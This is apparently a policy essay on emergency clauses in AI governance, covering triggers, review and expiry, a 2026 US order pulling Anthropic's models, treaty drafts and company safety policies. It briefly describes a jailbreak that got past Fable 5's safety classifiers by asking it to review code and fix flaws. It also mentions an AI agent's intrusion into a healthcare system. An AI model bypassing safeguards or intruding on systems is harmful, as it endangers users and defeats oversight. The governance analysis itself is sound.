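# Verifiable triggers and automatic expiry for emergency clauses in AI governance settlements

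## What a crisis clause is and how it can be abused

An AI settlement is a lasting agreement, national or international, that limits who may develop advanced AI, how far and under whose supervision. None is in force. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians that the world still lacks both the political will and the ability to make, verify and enforce agreements to stop pushing the frontier of AI (testimony on openparliament.ca). A settlement might include a development pause, a rule that halts or caps the training of more capable AI systems. A pause needs an enforcer, meaning a state, coalition or agency with the power to make others comply.

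A crisis clause suspends a limit in an agreement, or grants extra powers, once somebody has determined that an emergency exists. It provides for events that the drafters did not foresee, which any lasting agreement will meet. Suppose a pause has held for three years, and a state outside it turns out to be training a system that can break into power grids. The members may want to train a defensive system, which the pause forbids. Or suppose the enforcer learns of a hidden data centre and has no right to enter it. Without a crisis clause, the parties would probably break the agreement when the pressure got high enough. But the clause also gives whoever can invoke it a lawful way around the settlement, which they can use by inventing an emergency or exaggerating a small one.

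### Lifting a limit and adding a power

Some crisis clauses lift a restraint. Under a pause, that means an override: a party does what the settlement normally forbids, such as resuming training. Other crisis clauses add power, usually to the enforcer, which may then inspect more widely, seize hardware or shut systems down. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026 and the subject of DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), would add power.)

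The motives for abuse differ. With an override, the party under restraint gains from a false claim. A state that fears it has fallen behind can allege that a rival has a secret programme and ask to start training again. A model trained during a three-week override still exists after the override ends, and even if its owner deletes it, the engineers still know how they built it.

An enforcer can benefit from abusing a clause that gives it added powers, and the harm mostly grows with time. Inspectors sent to one data centre may stay on, or the enforcer may use its inspections against foreign competitors of its own companies. Ending the powers ends most of that harm, though inspectors will still know any trade secrets they saw. Automatic expiry ends an emergency power on a fixed date unless a new decision renews it, so it probably protects better against an enforcer that exceeds its role than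 against a false override. A state that is both the enforcer and a leading developer could have reason to abuse either kind of clause.

### The parts of a clause

Whatever it does, a crisis clause has the same working parts, and they come into play in roughly this order.

1. Evidence: the measurements, documents or test results that bear on whether something is wrong. The invoker, the party that asks for the emergency powers, often controls them. It can forge evidence, but showing only the alarming half is cheaper and harder to prove.
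2. Trigger: the condition that must hold before the clause takes effect. "A training run above a stated size at an undeclared site" is a verifiable trigger, one that parties who distrust each other can check against the same evidence. "A grave threat to security" is not.
3. Declaring body: the institution that decides whether the trigger has been met. If the invoker is also the declaring body, even a precise trigger does little, because the invoker applies it to itself.
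4. Powers granted: what the declaration permits, to whom and against whom. A real but narrow emergency can serve as the pretext for very broad powers.
5. Term: how long the powers last if nobody does anything.
6. Review: a check by someone other than the declaring body, who can see the evidence and end the measure.
7. Return to normal: the conditions and steps by which the limit comes back into force, or the extra powers lapse.

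In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) similarly divides the power to stop an AI system into four questions: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may resume, so drafters seem to forget that part.

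### False alarms and missed emergencies

A crisis clause can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, someone uses emergency powers when there is no emergency, whether by mistake or in bad faith. In a missed emergency, the emergency is real but the powers are used too late or not at all. Perez illustrates both with the stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders.

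Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed emergencies, and vice versa. Suppose the evidence is summarized in a single score *s*, and the clause takes effect when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. The false-alarm rate is P(*s* > *t* | no emergency), the chance of a score above the threshold when there is no emergency, and the miss rate is P(*s* ≤ *t* | emergency). Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in calm times and on 2 in an emergency. With *t* at 1, each error rate is about 16%. Raising *t* to 2 cuts the false-alarm rate to about 2% but raises the miss rate to 50%. Lowering *t* to 0 does the reverse. As long as the two curves overlap, changing the threshold reduces one error rate only by increasing the other.

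Better evidence can reduce both errors because it separates the curves. If emergencies scored around 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would keep each error rate at about 2%.

If an invoker acting in bad faith can push the score up by 1 in calm times, by exaggerating or leaving things out, the false-alarm rate with *t* at 1 rises from 16% to 50%. The other parties can bring it back to 16% by raising *t* to 2, but then an honest invoker fails to get the powers in half of all real emergencies. The mere possibility of cheating therefore leaves honest parties without the powers in more real emergencies, which is the main reason to want triggers that an invoker cannot easily manipulate.

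The model leaves out time. A second inspection or an outside opinion improves the evidence but takes days, and an emergency recognised after the damage counts as a miss. Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on what the clause permits.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest real case in AI so far is an order the US government issued in June 2026. It came under ordinary export-control law, outside any AI settlement, and it shut models down, so it is more relevant to clauses that add power than to overrides. Even so, nearly every part of a crisis clause is either present in the order or conspicuously absent.

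Anthropic, a US AI developer, released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look harmful.

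Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

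The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

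The two sides disagreed about the evidence, and each had a case. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Digital Today, the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings before the order, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. The White House described export controls as a last resort after hours of persuasion. An official also told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic's own description gives this some support, since the company rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with a guard in front of it, which Amazon had bypassed at least once.

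Anthropic replied that the guard had worked where it mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. When the company later tested more widely, several less capable models found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an actual exploit. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process.

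Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had just filed for a stock-market listing, which gave it a strong incentive to find the flaw minor. Its view did have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. A group of cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

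The two positions may be compatible. Anthropic was measuring what the bypass had produced, which was little, while officials seem to have been worried about what a wider bypass could expose. A trigger written in advance would have settled which of the two counted.

No such trigger was public. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of not taking the problem seriously. But the framework in that order was voluntary. A company's attitude is also a poor trigger, since it doesn't determine whether the company's model is dangerous.

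The legal basis became public when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick relied on two provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave a finding of risk a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using those grounds to cover every foreign person in the world.

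It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. For years the department had not treated remote access to cloud software as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user of Fable sees its answers but never its inner workings. The essay also anticipates the reply that foreign laboratories can put masses of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

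Lutnick wrote that the controls would apply "until further notice". They lasted 18 days, but the letter set no date for them to expire automatically.

The decision also received little review. The Commerce Secretary made the declaration at President Trump's direction, and the officials who had pressed Anthropic to pull the model belonged to the same administration. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none for this type of letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had done the assessment work. A month earlier, on 18 June, four House members from both parties had sent Lutnick twelve questions covering most of what the public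 could not see, including the technical tests behind the finding, the criteria for lifting the order, a timeline and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

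The change in between was a new classifier, which by Anthropic's figures blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's earlier fixes as inadequate, so the government does appear to have tested something before it relented. The fix also moved a threshold, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Anthropic's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and the new one flags harmless requests even more often during routine programming.

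None of this shows bad faith, though some observers suspected it because the administration and the company had clashed before. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and that the Pentagon had then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Others thought that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. The NSA's review, the rejected fixes and the quick return are consistent with an honest worry about security, but also with a government that wanted to punish the company and then secured a deal. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or extreme hawkishness on national security. He might have been able to tell if there had been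 a published finding and a trigger fixed beforehand.

### Emergency claims that ask for restraint

In June the government used the language of national security to take AI models away rather than to build them faster. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders similarly called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence. The speech had no legal force, and no vote followed. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

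As evidence, Sanders cited disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Under the bill he and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would have no fixed end date and would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules.

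Sanders also told the Senate that perhaps the experts' fears "are misplaced", but "I would rather be safe than sorry" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). A government could use the same argument to justify breaking a pause because a rival might be training models in secret.

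## Emergency provisions in AI treaty drafts, laws and company policies

Few binding rules exist on stopping an AI system. Perez found them in only 7 of the 40 instruments he examined. Most detailed emergency provisions are in drafts that no government has adopted, or in company policies that the companies can rewrite.

Two of the drafts are closely related. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The institute is a non-profit that wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence.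 Both drafts would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a quarter of the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. The table below compares provisions from these three texts, as well as the EU's AI Act and one company policy.

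| Provision | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to limits, Scher and colleagues, Art. III | Inaction "poses a security risk" | Head of the technical body | 30 days, unless confirmed | The US and China, each with a veto |
| The same, If Anyone Builds It, Art. III | The same | The same | 30 days, unless confirmed | A 15-member council, by majority |
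| Order to pause training, both drafts, Art. IV | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour | The technical body | Until that body deems training safe | The US or China in the first draft; no special review in the second |
| Protective action, If Anyone Builds It, Art. XII | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Any member state | No fixed date | The council, afterwards |
| Withdrawal, If Anyone Builds It, Art. XV | "Extraordinary events" | The state that leaves | Permanent, after 12 months' notice | Nobody |
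| Withdrawal, Finke | "Extraordinary events" | The state that leaves | Permanent, after 4 months' notice | Nobody named |
| Qualified alert, EU AI Act, Art. 90 | Reason to suspect a concrete risk across the EU | Expert panel alerts, Commission acts | No fixed date | EU courts |
| Looser safeguards, OpenAI's framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | No fixed date | No outside body |

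### A thirty-day power to move the limits

In both treaty drafts, a Director-General runs the technical staff and, in an emergency, can immediately change the computing limit, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. This is a provisional measure, a short emergency action taken before verification that ends unless it is confirmed. The design is sensible because it lets an official act quickly while governments take longer to decide whether to keep the change.

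Under the plan from Scher and colleagues, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree for an emergency change to last more than thirty days. Neither could prolong the response to a false alarm on its own, but either could end the response to a real emergency by withholding consent. Each also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so either might be able to cancel an emergency change on its first day. The article leaves unclear whether the thirty days are protected from this veto.

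The annotated treaty has a fifteen-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the members don't reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. This means no single rival can block a response, but a small bloc can keep an emergency measure in force.

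Neither draft restricts emergency changes to lowering the training limit. The drafters probably had tightening in mind, for example after a discovery that makes smaller training runs dangerous. But a Director-General who thought that inaction posed a security risk could also raise the limit, which would be an override. The drafts rate an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, at 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, about 7,800 of them could finish a run ten times the original limit within thirty days, and the model would still exist after the emergency change expired.

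The annotated treaty also makes it easier to lift the limit for everyone than to grant one exception. An exception for a medical model, for example, needs a two-thirds vote of the council, while a general change to the limit needs only a simple majority, or no vote for the first thirty days. Article III of either draft allows the Director-General to issue the same change again on day 31.

The parties could easily fix most of these problems by forbidding repeat declarations and allowing only emergency changes that add restraint. But the drafts would then have no way to override their restrictions in an emergency. Scher and colleagues foresee pressure for such an override, because they expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

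The order to pause training is simpler. If monitors see worrying behaviour in a permitted run, the technical body can halt that run, or a whole class of runs, until it deems them safe. The trigger is vague and the body reviews its own order. Still, the order would be hard to use to escape the settlement, because it can only stop training runs. A government is more likely to abuse it by pressuring the body's staff to delay a rival.

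### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII of the annotated treaty is the most dangerous provision in any of these texts. A member state may take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits or imminently intends to. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state can act alone, without asking the council first.

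Part of the trigger could be verified. Article II treats any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an attacker need only prove that the other side ran a banned training run, without proving its intent. Chip records or inspections could confirm the run. The words "imminently intends" are not tied to any similarly verifiable act, so a state could cite an intercepted message or a source whom nobody else can question.

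The draft does include safeguards. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the acting state may not use it as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. But the statement need not include the evidence, and the state may delay it for as long as security requires. States should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the acting state would presumably decide whether it faces one.

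Other parts of the treaty could produce evidence quickly. A state with a concern can notify the suspected state, which must acknowledge within 36 hours and explain itself within five days (Article XI). A majority of the council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours (Article X). The draft does not explicitly require an attempt at inspection before any strike, though such a requirement would be reasonable, at least for strikes on a member's territory.

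The council examines every protective action after the attack. If it finds one unnecessary or badly aimed, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions against the offender. But Article III has no rule that stops the acting state from voting on its own case, and five great powers always have seats. The other members must also refrain from reprisals against "measured" actions, and attacker and victim would surely disagree about which actions are measured.

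A lawful procedure for force may still be better than none, because a government that truly feared extinction would probably strike anyway. But the article adds legal cover, which is most useful to a state whose evidence is weak.

### Leaving the agreement

Article XV lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The drafters took this supreme-interest withdrawal clause from nuclear treaties. It is self-judging, meaning the state that invokes the clause decides whether its conditions hold.

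The annotated treaty sets unusual terms for withdrawal. The state must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or permanently disable them. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. Inventing an emergency would therefore gain a state almost nothing if it obeyed these terms. But a state that meant to race ahead would presumably keep its chips, so the terms depend on the other members' willingness to seize the chips by force.

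Amending the treaty is no quicker. A third of the parties must support an amendment before it is formally considered, and all of them must then accept it. Alternatively, if the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days. Anyone with a real or pretended urgent reason to loosen the rules would look to the thirty-day power instead.

Finke starts from the worry that states won't join an agreement they cannot leave. He reviewed eight treaty regimes covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single state may withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

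He then graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement on four points: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the actual danger), verifiability, respect for sovereignty, and precedent.

- A fixed time limit scored high on verifiability and precedent, medium on sovereignty and low on accuracy. Everyone can read a calendar, but the date has no connection with whether AI has become safe. Developers who expect no renewal can also spend the last months preparing to sprint.
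- An extraordinary-events clause scored high on sovereignty, medium on precedent, and low on both accuracy and verifiability.
- A condition based on the absence of AI incidents scored high on verifiability, medium on accuracy and sovereignty, and low on precedent.

The last grade for verifiability seems generous. Finke points out that someone who wants the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose, and that it is often unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user or its maker. He cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. Parties might agree that an incident happened but not know who caused it.

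He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The expiry date applies to the limits themselves, which is the reverse of automatic expiry for an emergency power. This favours any party that wants to resume training, since it can refuse to renew. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the signatories decide, which would reduce the problem for everyone outside the subset.

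Finke would require four months' notice for withdrawal. He considers a scenario in which NATO's members and China have signed, but a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The signatories would need to be free to train again before it finishes. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is twelve months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke used the shorter time. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that he cites. Under the annotated treaty's twelve-month notice period, a country that built its centre in four months could run it for eight months before a signatory could lawfully respond.

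Finke's number depends on the size of the limit. He assumes that a run at the limit takes about as much computing as one US data centre contributes to a frontier model today. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, fewer than 800 H100 chips could complete such a run in a month, and a country could probably install them in an existing building. Finke accepts that a lower limit or faster construction would change the number. He also says he would recommend having no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

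The other parties could also use his four months to inspect the alleged data centre and find out whether it exists. His proposal doesn't require an inspection, and the withdrawal would go ahead whatever they found.

### European law and American bills

Under the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, separate bodies issue warnings and act on them. Article 90 allows a panel of independent scientists to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, and it must set out its facts and reasons.

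The Commission may then demand documents and evaluate the model. It can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The panel gains no powers by raising a false alarm, so it has less reason to raise one than an enforcer would. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can evaluate a model without one. The panel therefore does more to prevent missed emergencies than to restrain the Commission. The Act sets no end date for a restriction, though the provider can challenge it in court.

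The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A government that wanted to train a military model because of an alleged foreign threat would not need a crisis clause, since the limits would not apply to it. An AI settlement that copied this exclusion would leave out the projects its members feared most.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would add a power, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would tie the end of its pause to a new regulator's rules. Outsiders can check that condition fairly easily, but they can also manipulate it. Opponents of AI could keep the regulator from opening, and supporters could rush out a thin set of rules to end the pause.

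A third text is a draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress before the bill leaked in October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would need to point to an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

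This is much closer to a proper crisis clause than the June 2026 order, when the department acted alone and without a published trigger. The figures are less exact than they look, because a judge can count deaths only after a disaster. Beforehand, the judge has to assess how likely they are, and two experts could honestly differ on that by a factor of a hundred. The judge's independence probably does more good than the figures.

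### Companies that judge themselves

Company policies already contain something like an override, triggered by competitors' conduct. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

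Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Under the February 2026 rewrite, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Outsiders can check some of these triggers better than others. A release is public, and independent testers can examine the product. Whether a rival is "about to" pass a threshold depends on work inside its laboratories, and the size of a lead largely does too. One company could also relax its safeguards because of a second, and a third could then cite the first. If OpenAI kept its promise to stay more protective, that would slow this chain reaction.

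A newer proposal would give a public body part of the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but called for a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

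Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, and even internal training, that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

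Estimates of how much the wait would delay AI progress also indicate what a company might gain by escaping it. Lifland's median forecast is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rest on modelling by the same group, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

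Even so, a few months would matter to a government that believed it was in a race. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If American companies had to wait by law and Chinese companies did not, the American companies would probably ask Congress for a waiver as soon as that lead seemed to shrink. A law that imposes a wait should specify in advance who can grant a waiver and on what evidence.

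Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait for now, as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company would extend it if security was not good enough by January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

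Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer, objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough, and that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The 14-day rule also exempts research on safety, security and alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want), and the company decides which projects count. The newsletter concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so some delay probably did occur.

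Amodei had granted the general point in the same essay, where he warned against relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves without other checks. He proposes legislation and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has already let in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and he suggests that an evaluator could judge which research falls under the exemption.

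That answers part of the criticism, if the evaluators can see enough. The newsletter thezvi reports that AI companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. According to Tech Trenches, when METR published its findings on Anthropic in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For the waiting period, evaluators would need only a log of every job that used the new model during the 14 days and permission to publish what they found in it.

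## Fixed rules or judgement in deciding when an emergency exists

The treaty drafts trigger emergency powers with phrases such as "poses a security risk" and "worrisome", which leave most of the decision to whoever applies them. The drafters could have used numbers instead. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, a judge decides afterwards what was excessive in each case. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP is therefore a rule, and "a grave threat to security" is a standard.

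Kaplow compared rules with standards. Lawmakers writing a rule must think through cases that may never arise, whereas a standard takes less work to write but more to apply, because somebody must think through each case anew. Rules therefore suit frequent and similar events, and standards suit rare and varied ones such as emergencies. This seems to favour judgement, but the comparison mostly concerns the effort of finding the right answer. In a crisis, the party deciding may not have time for that effort and may not want the right answer.

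### The case for judgement

The classic argument for judgement comes from Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defended "prerogative", a ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against the law. He argued that legislatures are not always in session, are too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee every accident. In his example, a law that protects an innocent man's house does harm if it stops the ruler from pulling the house down to keep a fire from spreading.

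Locke also described how people let good princes use prerogative as they pleased, and how weak or bad successors then used the same freedom for their own ends, until the people limited it by law wherever it had hurt them. He thought the reigns of good princes could be the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors cited them as precedents. An honest override in the third year of a pause would similarly set a precedent for the next party to invoke the clause. If the parties tightened the clause only after a dishonest override, they would be too late to reverse that override.

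Locke had no good answer to the question of who should judge. If a ruler claims prerogative, and the legislature can meet only when he summons it, there is "no judge on earth" between them. The people can then only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant resistance. For states in an AI settlement, the equivalent would be to leave the agreement or fight.

The German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or spell out what will be necessary to end it. In his view, a constitution can at most name who may act. Schmitt called this person the sovereign because he decides both whether the emergency exists and what to do about it.

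Schmitt's point about foresight is hard to deny, since no list of dangers is complete. But it doesn't follow that the power to respond must be unlimited, as he also concluded. Drafters who cannot name the next danger from AI can still specify who may declare an emergency, that the powers end after thirty days, and that no declaration permits a larger training run.

Schmitt's career illustrates the risk of clauses that only name the person in charge. Schwab, who translated the book, recounts that by 1932 Schmitt saw no alternative to President Hindenburg using his full emergency powers to save the German state from extremist parties. In February 1933 Hindenburg used those powers to suspend civil liberties at the request of Hitler's government. That autumn Schmitt published a treatise in which he tried to give the one-party state a constitutional form.

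A more recent version of the argument rests on how legislatures behave. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), Posner and Vermeule compared how American lawmakers responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial collapse of 2008. Both times Congress delegated large new powers to the executive. They attribute this to broad political processes rather than to anything in the constitution, and think Schmitt's account of lawmaking explains it best. But Congress was not entirely passive in 2008. The House first voted down the bank rescue, and the final law created oversight bodies that were missing from the Treasury's original three-page proposal.

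Frightened legislators may replace even a well-written rule as soon as it starts to bind, which is probably a more serious objection to rules than Schmitt's. The objection applies only partly to an AI settlement between states. Congress can give a president new powers by majority vote, while the parties to a treaty usually need each other's consent to change it, and a rival has little reason to consent. But a state that ignores a treaty has less to fear from courts than a president does.

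### The case for rules

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of national traditions, divides the debate into two camps. Extralegalists think a serious crisis calls for responses outside the law. Legalists want every response to stay within the law, typically through limited emergency powers written into the constitution.

The oldest model of emergency powers that Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) describe in *The law of the exception* is the Roman dictatorship. The consuls, the Republic's two chief magistrates, named a dictator on the Senate's advice. He held sweeping powers for at most six months to restore the ordinary constitution, but he did not declare the emergency himself. In what they call the legislative model, common in modern democracies, the legislature grants the executive emergency powers by statute. It is then supposed to monitor their use, investigate abuses, and extend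 or end the powers.

Both models leave somebody to judge whether an emergency exists, so neither depends on foreseeing the danger. Their fixed rules cover who decides, for how long, and for what purpose.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a different reason to prefer rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which applies even to a well-meaning government. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and says it will not protect any that are built there. People build anyway because they correctly expect that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to build levees. The government makes the best choice at every step, yet ends up paying to protect houses it didn't want. A law against building on the plain would have left everyone better off.

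A pause could fail in the same way. If developers expect an override whenever a rival seems close, they will keep chips and engineers ready. Members would then be more likely to grant an override, because it would produce a new model sooner and refusing it would waste a larger investment. A rule that a rival's seeming close is not grounds for an override would discourage these preparations, if developers believed the rule would be followed.

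Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow and difficult to change, except in emergencies. They didn't say who should decide what counts as an emergency.

### How likely must an emergency be?

A body with no stake in the outcome still needs to know how sure it must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Acting prevents *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives:

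*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

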